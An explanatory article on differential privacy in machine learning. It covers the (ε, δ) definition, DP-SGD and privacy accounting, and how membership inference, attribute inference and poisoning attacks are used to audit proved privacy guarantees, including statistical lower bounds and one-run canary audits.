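# Membership inference, attribute inference and poisoning as tests of differential privacy in machine learning

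## What differential privacy promises about a trained model

Differential privacy (DP) is a limit on how much the output of a randomised algorithm can depend on any one record in its input. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. It has since become the standard formal measure of privacy in machine learning, where the algorithm is a training procedure and the output is a trained model. Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), define the limit, and larger values mean weaker privacy. Developers obtain these numbers by mathematical proof. Researchers then check them with audits, in which they attack the training procedure and measure how much it leaks.

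### What a patient could fear

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and releases it to the public. A stranger might work out from the model that a particular woman's record was in the training data. That would often be harmless, but it would reveal her diagnosis if every patient in the data had HIV or cancer. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives this exception, though it questions whether such attacks are usually certain enough to matter. An employer who already knows her age and postcode might use the model to infer something else about her. At worst, someone might recover her whole record. Small hospitals have more reason to worry than large ones, because models trained on small cohorts often memorise their training data, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points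 out.

Not everything a model reveals about a patient is a leak. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) explains the distinction with an example. A good model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not suggest it for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

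It can be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it has learned a general pattern or memorised one person's record. The team prompted a model of hospital records with the opening of one patient's history, which included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations, which is a reasonable medical inference. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged from the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The team flagged this prediction as suspicious, but falls and heavy drinking do go together, so the prediction alone cannot show whether the model had memorised a patient.

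DP replaces that judgement with a comparison between the model the hospital trained and the one the same procedure would have produced without this patient's record. If the two would be much the same, whatever the model reveals about her comes from general patterns in other people's records and is not a breach under DP's definition.

### The definition

Write M for the training algorithm, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

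Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped, which limits how much the change can lower a probability.

If an outcome would occur 1% of the time without a patient's record, including her record can raise that to at most about 2.7% when ε = 1 and δ is negligible. With ε = 10, the multiplier e^ε is about 22,000, and the limit is so close to 100% that it hardly restricts anything. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML* that analysts typically choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. The formal guarantee for a neural network is therefore often far weaker than for an average.

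The probabilities in the definition come only from randomness in the training algorithm, such as the starting weights, the choice of records for each batch and the added noise. They don't depend on how patients came to the hospital or on what an attacker believes. If the hospital ran its training code a thousand times on the same data, it would get somewhat different models, and the definition compares the distribution of those models with the distribution it would get from a neighbouring dataset. DP is therefore a property of the training procedure, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single set of trained weights is differentially private.

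The limit holds for every dataset, including ones no hospital would hold, and for every record, including that of a patient with a disease nobody else has. It also holds for every set of outputs S, such as all the models that give the patient's record an unusually high probability, or all the models that answer "yes" to a certain query. The limit holds even if an attacker knows every other record in the data. The attacker also cannot weaken it by analyzing the model after its release, because any computation that does not use the private data again keeps the same ε and δ.

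δ needs more care than its size suggests. Imagine an algorithm that publishes each patient's full record with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0. In a hospital with 100,000 patients and δ = 1/100,000, it would on average expose one of them completely. For this reason the usual advice, which Ponomareva and colleagues repeat, is to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. The Gaussian noise in common training methods does not fail in this all-or-nothing way: for any smaller δ there is some larger ε at which the guarantee still holds.

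### Two kinds of neighbouring datasets

"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under add/remove, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under replacement, the datasets are the same size and one record takes the place of another. (A variant replaces the record with a blank one, and in practice its ε means about the same as under add/remove.) Add/remove suits the concern that someone will learn whether a patient was in the data. If the patient's presence is already known but her diagnosis is secret, replacement is a better fit, because the two datasets can contain the same woman with and without the disease.

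A guarantee of the first kind implies one of the second kind, at a price. Let R be all the records except the one in question, let z be the true record and z′ its replacement. No single step of adding or removing leads from R + z to R + z′, but two steps do, by way of R:

Pr[M(R + z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(R + z′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(R + z′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

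An (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. For example, a model with ε = 2 and δ = one in a million for adding or removing a record has ε = 4 and δ = 8.4 in a million for replacing one.

This conversion works for any algorithm, but it is often too pessimistic for a particular one. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, calculated the replacement guarantee directly for the standard private training method and got a smaller ε than doubling gives, though it can still be much larger than the add/remove ε. Most software libraries for private training report only the add/remove ε, so a reader concerned about a hidden diagnosis can easily rely on the wrong number. Comparing ε between papers can also mislead, because an ε of 2 under replacement is a stronger guarantee than an ε of 2 under add/remove.

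### DP-SGD and its proved ε

The standard method for private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model in many small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of records and computes each record's gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to fit that record better. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters accordingly, with no limit on how much one unusual record can change the model. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on a step and adds noise to mask the influence that remains.

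One step runs as follows. The algorithm draws a batch at random, including each record with some small probability q. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and clips it: if the length of g exceeds a fixed cap C, the algorithm scales it down to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random vector Z, divides by the expected batch size B, and moves the parameters θ by a step of size η:

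θ_new = θ − (η/B) · (Σ clip(g, C) + Z), where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.

Dividing the noisy sum by B amounts to averaging the gradients and adding noise that is B times smaller.

The privacy guarantee needs both clipping and noise. Clipping limits the shift in the sum from adding or removing one patient to at most C, and the noise has a spread of σC, so the patient's largest possible effect is 1/σ of that spread, whatever cap the developer picks. Clipping alone gives no formal guarantee. Noise alone doesn't either, since one enormous gradient could stand out above any fixed amount of it. Replacing a patient can shift the sum by up to 2C, when the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, which corresponds to the factor of two between the kinds of neighbouring dataset. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*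 (2026) reports that switching to replacement requires doubling the noise.

That guarantee covers one step, and training takes thousands. The crudest bound adds up the leakage from every step, so if each step satisfies (ε₀, δ₀), then T steps satisfy (Tε₀, Tδ₀). For a neural network, this bound is too large to be useful, but it can be tightened for two reasons. First, any given record is absent from most batches, and an observer cannot tell which ones, which reduces a small per-step ε₀ to roughly qε₀. Second, each step gives noisy and sometimes misleading evidence about a record, so the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

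Programs called accountants do this sum properly. The privacy loss for an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability on D and its probability on D′, and it varies with the noise. An accountant tracks how the loss accumulates over all the steps, then finds an ε that the total exceeds with a probability of only about δ.

Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = one in a million. One pass through the data takes 200 steps, for which an accountant based on Rényi divergence proves ε = 1.2. A newer accountant, which computes the distribution of the privacy loss numerically, proves ε = 0.59 for the same pass. After 100 passes, the figures are 4.95 and 4.62. Under the newer method, 100 times as much training increases ε only about eightfold. Switching to the newer accountant roughly halves ε for the first pass without any change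 to the model.

### Several records at once

A patient may have more than one record. If each row of the hospital's data is one admission, then a guarantee for one row protects one admission, and a woman with 20 admissions must rely on something weaker. Group privacy is what DP gives for k records at once. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, state it in this form, for datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in at most k records:

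Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The proof chains k single changes together, just as the conversion above chained two. With k = 2, the last term becomes (1 + e^ε)δ, which matches that conversion. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. Ponomareva and colleagues work through an example with k = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, and arrive at ε = 40. The multiplier e^40 has 18 digits, so for practical purposes the patient with 20 admissions has no guarantee left. They recommend that developers either cap the number of records per person or treat everything a person contributed as a single record from the start.

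Because of group privacy, a tester who plants k identical records to make leakage easier to see must divide the measured ε by k before comparing it with the proved ε.

### Proofs from above, attacks from below

A proof covers all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs, so the ε it yields is an upper bound on the true leakage, as long as the code does what the proof assumes. An attack gives a lower bound, using one pair of datasets and one set of outputs. Suppose a tester finds that some outcome occurs in 60% of the models trained with a record and in 10% of those trained without it. The ratio is 6, so, leaving aside δ and sampling error, the algorithm's ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8.

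A failed attack does not show that a model is private. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, warn that an attack's failure rate does not indicate how the system would fare against other attacks. When the measured lower bound is far below the proved upper bound, the proof may be loose or the attack may be weak, and the gap does not show which.

Attacks are useful even when a proof already guarantees the worst case, partly because proofs can be very loose. Jagielski and colleagues note that successive refinements had shrunk the proved ε of DP-SGD by factors of more than 1,000 compared with the naive analysis, and that finding the smallest valid ε for an arbitrary algorithm is provably intractable. The usual proof also assumes that the attacker has more access than he is likely to have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP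 Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof assumes he sees the model after every training step. Our hospital releases only the last version. The code can also contain errors, in which case the proof may not apply to the algorithm that was actually run.

The remaining reason is that few people can say what an ε of 4 means for them, and a demonstrated attack is easier to grasp. NIST, the US standards institute, has complained that a lack of standards hampers the use of DP, and gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software makes re-identification impossible. It has published a whole document on how to judge such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing to cryptanalysis, the practice of trying to break ciphers, which cannot prove a cipher safe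 but helps people decide which ciphers to design and deploy.

Audits of trained models mainly use three attacks. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker guesses one attribute of a person whose other attributes they already know. In poisoning, the tester adds or substitutes training records chosen to make any leakage as visible as possible.

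## How one definition yields three tests

Membership inference, attribute inference and poisoning all end with the attacker looking at the hospital's model and guessing whether the hospital trained it on dataset D or D′. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test, and the definition of DP limits how well any such test can work.

### An attack as a statistical test

Let D contain a patient's record and let D′ be the same data without it. The attacker may use any method he likes, from a single comparison to a second neural network, but for each model he might receive he ends up saying "in" or "out". Call S the set of models for which he says "in". His true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that he says "in" when the record was there, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. His false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that he says "in" when it was not, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. These are the two probabilities in the definition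 of DP, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

An attacker who tosses coins to make up his mind is only mixing several sets S, and the limit holds for the mixture too.

Suppose an attacker accepts wrongly identifying 1% of absent patients as present. If δ is negligible, he can correctly identify at most 7.4% of the present patients at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the bound is about 30, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

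Another limit comes from his "out" answers. Applying the definition to the models for which he says "out", with D and D′ swapped, gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

At ε = 8 and a false positive rate of 1%, the definition caps the true positive rate at 99.97%, so it guarantees the patients little protection.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the first inequality for δ = 0. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended the result to any δ and proved the converse: if every test on every pair of neighbouring datasets obeys both limits, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private. So if an algorithm breaks its claimed guarantee, some test on some pair of neighbouring datasets would expose it, but the right pair and test are hard to find. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*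 (2024) proposes as an axiom that any definition of differential privacy should rest on hypothesis testing.

### The best possible success rate

Now let a fair coin decide whether the patient's record goes in. The attacker's success rate is then the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Write m for his miss rate, 1 − TPR. With δ = 0, the two limits become

m + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1

FPR + e^ε · m ≥ 1.

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(m + FPR) ≥ 2. His overall error rate is half of m + FPR, so it is at least 1/(1 + e^ε), and therefore

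success ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The limit is 0.73 for ε = 1, 0.88 for ε = 2, 0.98 for ε = 4 and 0.9997 for ε = 8, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing. (Jagielski and colleagues give "approximately 86%" for ε = 2, slightly below the formula's value.) A positive δ raises the limit to (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which makes almost no difference at the usual values of δ. Uneven odds change the limit much more, and they are common when the attacker is guessing an attribute.

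Some algorithms do leak this much. Suppose the hospital answers one yes/no question about a patient and lies with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). That satisfies DP with exactly this ε, and an attacker who believes the answer reaches the limit. Nobody can therefore tighten this limit without knowing more about the algorithm. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the best attack on a particular algorithm may fall well short of it. But a developer who reports ε = 8 has ruled out only attackers who are wrong less than about once in 3,000 guesses, and any further protection has to come from something other than the guarantee.

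### Two bounds on advantage

Many papers report an attack's advantage over guessing, defined as TPR − FPR. It is 0 for an attacker who ignores the model and 1 for one who is always right. With even odds, it equals twice the success rate minus 1, so for δ = 0 the limit above becomes

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, with an extra 2δ in the numerator for the general case. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) had shown in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, a weaker bound that is still in use. Because an advantage can never exceed 1, the weaker bound is uninformative when ε is above ln 2 (about 0.69), as it is for most private neural networks.

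The bound from Yeom and colleagues is loose because of one step in the proof. DP limits the attacker's advantage to (e^ε − 1) times the miss rate, and the proof replaces the miss rate with 1, its largest possible value, even though an attacker who misses every member has no advantage. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) gives a better bound, 1 − e^(−ε) when δ = 0, by replacing the true positive rate with 1 instead. This bound is also loose, because when δ = 0 an attacker who recognises every member must also label every non-member as a member, and so has no advantage. Humphries and colleagues avoid the problem by using both inequalities at once.

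| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The choice of bound also matters to an auditor who uses an attack to infer a minimum value for ε. If he measures an advantage of 0.46, the tight bound implies that ε is at least 1, whereas the bound of Yeom and colleagues implies only that it is at least 0.38.

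### Which "for every" each attack probes

Because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, write an algorithm's true ε, for a given δ, as the largest value of

ln( (Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] )

over all neighbouring D and D′ and all S. An audit tries only some of these combinations. The attacker's method determines S. The pair of datasets consists of the other patients' records R, the target record z, and whatever takes the place of z in the neighbouring dataset. The three attacks differ in how the tester fills in these parts.

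In membership inference, the tester compares what happens when z is present with what happens when it is absent or replaced by another person's record. R is usually real data and z an ordinary patient's record. Yeom and colleagues, for instance, describe a game in which someone trains a model on randomly drawn records, then gives the attacker either one of those records or a fresh one from the same population. The score is an average over patients and datasets, so it can hide an attack that works very well on a few patients. An attack that is always right about one patient in a thousand and right half the time about the rest has a success rate of 50.05%.

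A tester can make the same game stricter by changing how the record is chosen. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of picking it. A random draw measures average privacy, a record fixed in advance measures one individual's privacy, and a record the attacker chooses measures the worst case. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines four such games, and the strictest fixes both a worst-case record and a worst-case dataset.

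In attribute inference, the two datasets contain different versions of one patient's record, so the ε for replacement applies. The attack tests only replacements that change the inferred attribute and leave the rest of the record the same. Wasserman and Zhou stated their theorem for this kind of comparison, as a test of whether one person's entry has the value s or the value t. The general conversion turns an add/remove ε of 2 into a replacement ε of 4, which raises the limit on the probability of guessing correctly between two equally likely diagnoses from 0.88 to 0.98.

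In poisoning, the tester chooses R, z and the replacement, and none of them has to resemble real patient data. This test comes closest to the definition, which Salem and colleagues recast as a game in which the attacker picks both datasets. The tester usually still guesses whether a record was present, but chooses data that should make the answer easiest to see. Jagielski and colleagues plant k poisoned records at once, which raises the limit on the tester's success rate to e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)). With four such records and a claimed ε of 1, guessing right 98% of the time does not yet show that the algorithm violates its privacy guarantee.

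*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of whole records as one game. The three differ only in which part of the data is unknown: one bit for membership inference, the missing attributes for attribute inference, and the full record for reconstruction.

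### A faulty counting program

A program simpler than a neural network shows how much the choice of dataset can matter. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of its patients who have HIV. One patient can change this number by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose density falls by a factor of e for each unit of distance from its centre, gives ε = 1 and δ = 0. The hospital claims ε = 1, unaware that a programming mistake makes the program add the noise only when the true count exceeds 10.

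A tester starts with membership inference on the hospital's own data, in which the target and 499 other patients have HIV. He runs the program many times with her record and many times without it. The true counts are 500 and 499, both far above 10, so the program adds noise every time. If he says "in" whenever the published number exceeds 500, his true positive rate is 50% and his false positive rate is 18.4%, apart from sampling error. The ratio is e, the maximum allowed at ε = 1. If he moves the threshold to 499.5, he is right 69.7% of the time. No attack on these two datasets can do better, and 69.7% is under the limit of 73%, so he finds nothing wrong.

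He then tests for attribute inference. The woman is now in the data both times, once with HIV in her record and once without. The counts are again 500 and 499, so he gets the same rates as before and again finds nothing wrong. Replacing a record changes this count by at most 1, just as removing one does, so ε does not double here.

Finally he tries poisoning. Free to submit any data he likes, he makes up a dataset in which nobody has HIV and a neighbouring one in which one person does. The program publishes exactly 0 for one and exactly 1 for the other. If he says "in" whenever he sees a 1, his true positive rate is 1 and his false positive rate is 0, and the inequality becomes

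1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No finite ε can satisfy this unless δ = 1, and a guarantee with δ = 1 permits anything.

This refutes the hospital's claim, but it does not show that anyone's diagnosis leaked. The hospital's published count was near 500 and had all the noise it should have. Diagnoses could leak if the hospital used the same program to count patients with a rare disease, or lent it to a small clinic. Membership inference on the clinic's real data might then expose the fault as well. Poisoning could easily have missed the fault, because adding invented HIV patients to the hospital's existing records would only have pushed the count further above 10.

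The fault is plausible. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks DP software for this kind of mistake, in which the path a program takes depends on private data. Anyone who reads the counter's code can see which datasets to try, but with a neural network nobody knows in advance which dataset and which record will leak most, so a tester who poisons the data has to search for them.

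### The trade-off curve

A single pair of ε and δ can describe an attacker's capabilities poorly. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed using a curve instead. For each false positive rate α, this trade-off curve gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve in distinguishing M(D) from M(D′). If the output reveals nothing, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, and the more the output reveals, the further the curve falls below that line. An algorithm satisfies f-differential privacy, or f-DP, if the curve for every pair of neighbouring datasets lies on or above a given function f.

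Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP is the special case

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

The two sloping lines are the two inequalities from the start of this section. They meet where the false positive rate equals the miss rate. With δ = 0, an attacker at this corner would reach the success limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Suppose the hospital repairs its counter but uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 instead of Laplace noise. The best attack on counts of 499 and 500 is then right 69.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for Laplace noise. Yet at δ = 1/100,000, the smallest ε for the Gaussian version is about 4.4, which gives a success limit of 98.8% in the formula. Someone who compared only the two values of ε, without the extra detail, would think the Gaussian counter was far less private.

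Gaussian noise protects patients less well than Laplace noise at very low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker can recognise at most 2.7 in 10,000 of the patients present under Laplace noise, but about 33 in 10,000 under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise occasionally gives the attacker strong evidence about someone. ε has to cover these rare cases, but they barely change the average success rate. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) therefore bounds the advantage separately for each false positive rate, and warns that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage.

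Dong and colleagues also proved that one trade-off curve is equivalent to a collection of (ε, δ) guarantees, with a δ for every ε. The Gaussian counter satisfies both ε = 4.4 with δ = 1/100,000 and ε = 0 with δ = 0.38. For the second pair, (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε) is 69.1%, exactly the success rate of the best attack, even though a δ that large would normally look absurd.

For Gaussian noise, a single number μ describes the whole curve. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if distinguishing its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. The Gaussian counter has μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues call borderline private. They consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 3 "basically non-private", since an attacker can then hold both error rates to 7%. They also proved that when an algorithm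 combines many steps that each leak a little, its trade-off curve approaches a Gaussian one. The Gaussian curve is therefore a natural approximation for DP-SGD, which takes thousands of small noisy steps. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) applies the idea to how developers state their guarantees.

An auditor who assumes the Gaussian shape can derive a much stronger lower bound on ε from the same attack. Suppose he measures a true positive rate of 9.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. The basic inequality implies only that ε is at least 2.2. On a Gaussian curve, the same two rates imply that μ is at least 1, and therefore that ε is at least 4.4 at δ = 1/100,000. If the true curve has some other shape, the higher figure may be wrong.

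## Turning attack results into a lower bound on ε

The limits that DP places on an attacker involve exact probabilities. A tester doesn't know these and has only a set of trained models and a count of how often the attack output "in". The steps from such counts to a lower bound on ε are the same for membership inference, attribute inference and poisoning.

### From counts to a bound

Jagielski and colleagues set out the usual procedure. The tester fixes two neighbouring datasets and a rule for saying "in". He trains T models on each dataset, with fresh randomness every time, and counts the "in" answers. He could simply divide one rate by the other, but a lucky streak would then inflate the result. So he replaces the true positive rate with the lowest value that his count makes plausible, replaces the false positive rate with the highest, and calculates

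ε ≥ ln( (TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high ).

TPR_low and FPR_high usually come from Clopper–Pearson intervals (1934). For 99% confidence, TPR_low is the true positive rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 0.5% of the time. FPR_high is the false positive rate at which a count at least as low as the observed one would occur 0.5% of the time. Both limits then hold together in at least 99% of audits. The intervals use the exact binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so they work even for a count of zero.

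Taken at face value, the earlier example's rates of 60% with the record and 10% without it imply an ε of at least 1.8. If the rates come from 500 models of each kind, their confidence limits are 54.2% and 14.0%, and the bound is about 1.4. With 50 models of each kind, the bound drops below 0.5.

The "out" answers sometimes give a better bound from the same models. In an example from Jagielski and colleagues, an attack outputs "in" at rates of 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2, and "out" at rates of 20% and 60%, a ratio of 3. The tester may use the larger ratio without lowering the confidence level, because both calculations use the same two limits.

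The number of trained models limits the bound, even for a perfect attack. Suppose 500 models are trained with the record and 500 without it, and the attack correctly identifies all of them. At 99% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 98.9% and the false positive rate is at most 1.1%, so the lower bound on ε is 4.54. Jagielski and colleagues reached this figure when they attacked models trained without noise, for which the true ε is infinite.

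Training more models raises the ceiling slowly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of their number. Doubling the number of models adds about 0.7. A tester would need about 15,800 perfect results on each dataset to establish that ε is at least 8. An audit of this kind with 500 models per dataset therefore cannot disprove a claim of ε = 8, however badly the software is broken. A higher confidence level lowers the ceiling. At 99.999%, a level that Annamalai and colleagues mention for critical applications, 500 perfect results per dataset yield a bound of only 3.70.

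If the tester plants k copies of a record, the two rates can differ by a factor of up to e^(kε) under group privacy, so the tester must divide the logarithm of their ratio by k. (If δ is positive, the tester instead solves the group-privacy inequality numerically.) For example, with eight copies and a perfect attack in 500 trainings per dataset, the bound is 4.54/8, or 0.57. Extra copies raise the bound only while the logarithm of the ratio grows by a larger factor than k.

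Most attacks produce a score for each model, such as its loss on the target record, and the tester must choose the threshold above which to guess "in". Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on each dataset to choose the threshold and another 500 on each to measure the two rates, a total of 2,000 models for a single bound. A tester who used the same scores to choose the threshold and compute the bound would tend to pick the threshold whose results were most inflated by chance. The Clopper–Pearson limits account for chance at one threshold fixed in advance, but not for the effect of picking the best of hundreds.

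### Assuming a Gaussian curve

Demonstrating a large ε takes many trials because the tester has to show that some outcome almost never happens without the record. If the tester assumes a Gaussian trade-off curve, he can instead measure error rates of 5% or 10%, which takes far fewer trials, and use the curve to extrapolate to rates of one in 100,000.

The tester computes upper limits for the false positive rate and the miss rate as before. The Gaussian curve through that point has

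μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_high) − Φ⁻¹(miss_high),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. To obtain ε at a chosen δ, he solves

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give both formulas and credit Nasr and colleagues with introducing the conversion to auditing in 2023. For a perfect attack on 500 models per dataset, μ is at least 4.61, which corresponds to an ε of about 30 at δ = 1/100,000. Without the assumption, the same models give a lower bound on ε of only 4.54.

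Those thousand models are too few to measure how often a one-in-100,000 event occurs, so the difference between 4.54 and 30 comes entirely from the assumed shape. The algorithm described earlier answers one yes/no question about a patient and lies with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). With ε = 2, it lies 11.9% of the time, and both error rates of the best attack are 11.9%. A tester who measured them exactly and applied the Gaussian conversion would get μ = 2.36 and report an ε of about 12 instead of 2.

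His figure for μ would still be correct in a narrower sense, because this algorithm does not satisfy Gaussian DP for any smaller μ. If a developer had claimed μ = 1, the measurement would refute the claim whatever the true curve looked like. The tester makes an error when he reads off ε at a different point on the Gaussian curve, because the algorithm does not follow that curve. For DP-SGD with thousands of small noisy steps, the assumption of a Gaussian curve has mathematical support, but a programming error can change the curve's shape as well as the amount of leakage.

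### Many records in one training run

Training 2,000 models is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead tests many records in a single model. Testers had already tried this, but they analyzed the results as if they were independent, even though results from the same model are not. Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that holds despite this dependence.

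The auditor selects m records, called canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. The remaining records are always included. He trains the model once and gives every canary a score. If he sees only the final model, the score can be how much training reduced the loss on that canary. If he sees every training step, he can add up how well each model update aligns with the canary's gradient.

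He then ranks the canaries by score, guesses "in" for the top ones and "out" for the bottom ones, and abstains on the rest, where his guesses would be little better than chance. Finally, he counts how many guesses match the coin flips.

Suppose the auditor knows how the coins fell for every canary but one. Before he sees the model, the odds that the remaining canary was included are even. With δ = 0, the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so his guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Because this bound holds however the other coins fell, he is no more likely to get any given number of guesses right out of r than to get at least that many heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. Dividing by m is unnecessary because the argument changes one canary at a time and does not rely on group privacy.

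For example, ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, allows 75% of guesses to be right on average. If the auditor makes 100 guesses, he needs at least 83 right to reject this value at 95% confidence. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time gives 83 or more heads in 100 flips only about 4% of the time. The lower bound he reports is the largest ε he can reject.

The number of guesses also limits the lower bound this method can establish. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes a test in which the auditors deliberately removed all the noise from a private algorithm. All 100 of their guesses were correct, yet they could not reject ε = 4, because an algorithm that satisfied ε = 4 could produce a perfect score with probability 0.168. At 95% confidence, 100 correct guesses out of 100 establish only that ε is at least 3.5. Establishing that ε is at least 8 would take about 8,900 guesses, all correct.

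Steinke and colleagues tested their audit on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images. They used 5,000 canaries with artificial gradients and observed every training step. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they reported lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

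Weak attacks can't fully explain why all four bounds fell short of the proved values, because Steinke and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation with ideal scores. They gave each of 100,000 canaries a score with Gaussian noise, which leaked exactly as much as a Gaussian counter with μ = 1. The true ε was 4.38 at δ = 1/100,000, but the best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

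The loss comes mostly from δ. An (ε, δ) guarantee does not rule out an algorithm that behaves well in 95% of runs and leaks information about many canaries at once in the other 5%. In the simulation, the bad runs of such an algorithm could reveal the answers to a further 1.3% of the guesses, even though δ is only 0.001%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for this, even though DP-SGD probably doesn't behave this way.

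A full trade-off curve can exclude it. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, kept the experiment but changed the calculation. Their auditor starts from a hypothetical curve f, usually Gaussian, and computes how likely his number of correct guesses would be if the algorithm satisfied it. If the probability is below a preset level, he rejects the curve, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains. He tries curves that allow more and more leakage until he can no longer reject one, then converts the last rejected curve into an ε, which again depends on the assumed shape. When Dorseuil and colleagues reran both audits on CIFAR-10 at a proved ε of 8, the original calculation gave an average of 3.57 and the new one 5.18. Both figures are somewhat inflated, for a reason explained below.

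*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves part of this assumption. It shows that a canary's total score over a long DP-SGD run with random batches approaches a Gaussian distribution, and it uses that result to audit a single run. The theorem applies to scores collected throughout training, so it does not by itself justify a Gaussian curve for someone who sees only the finished model.

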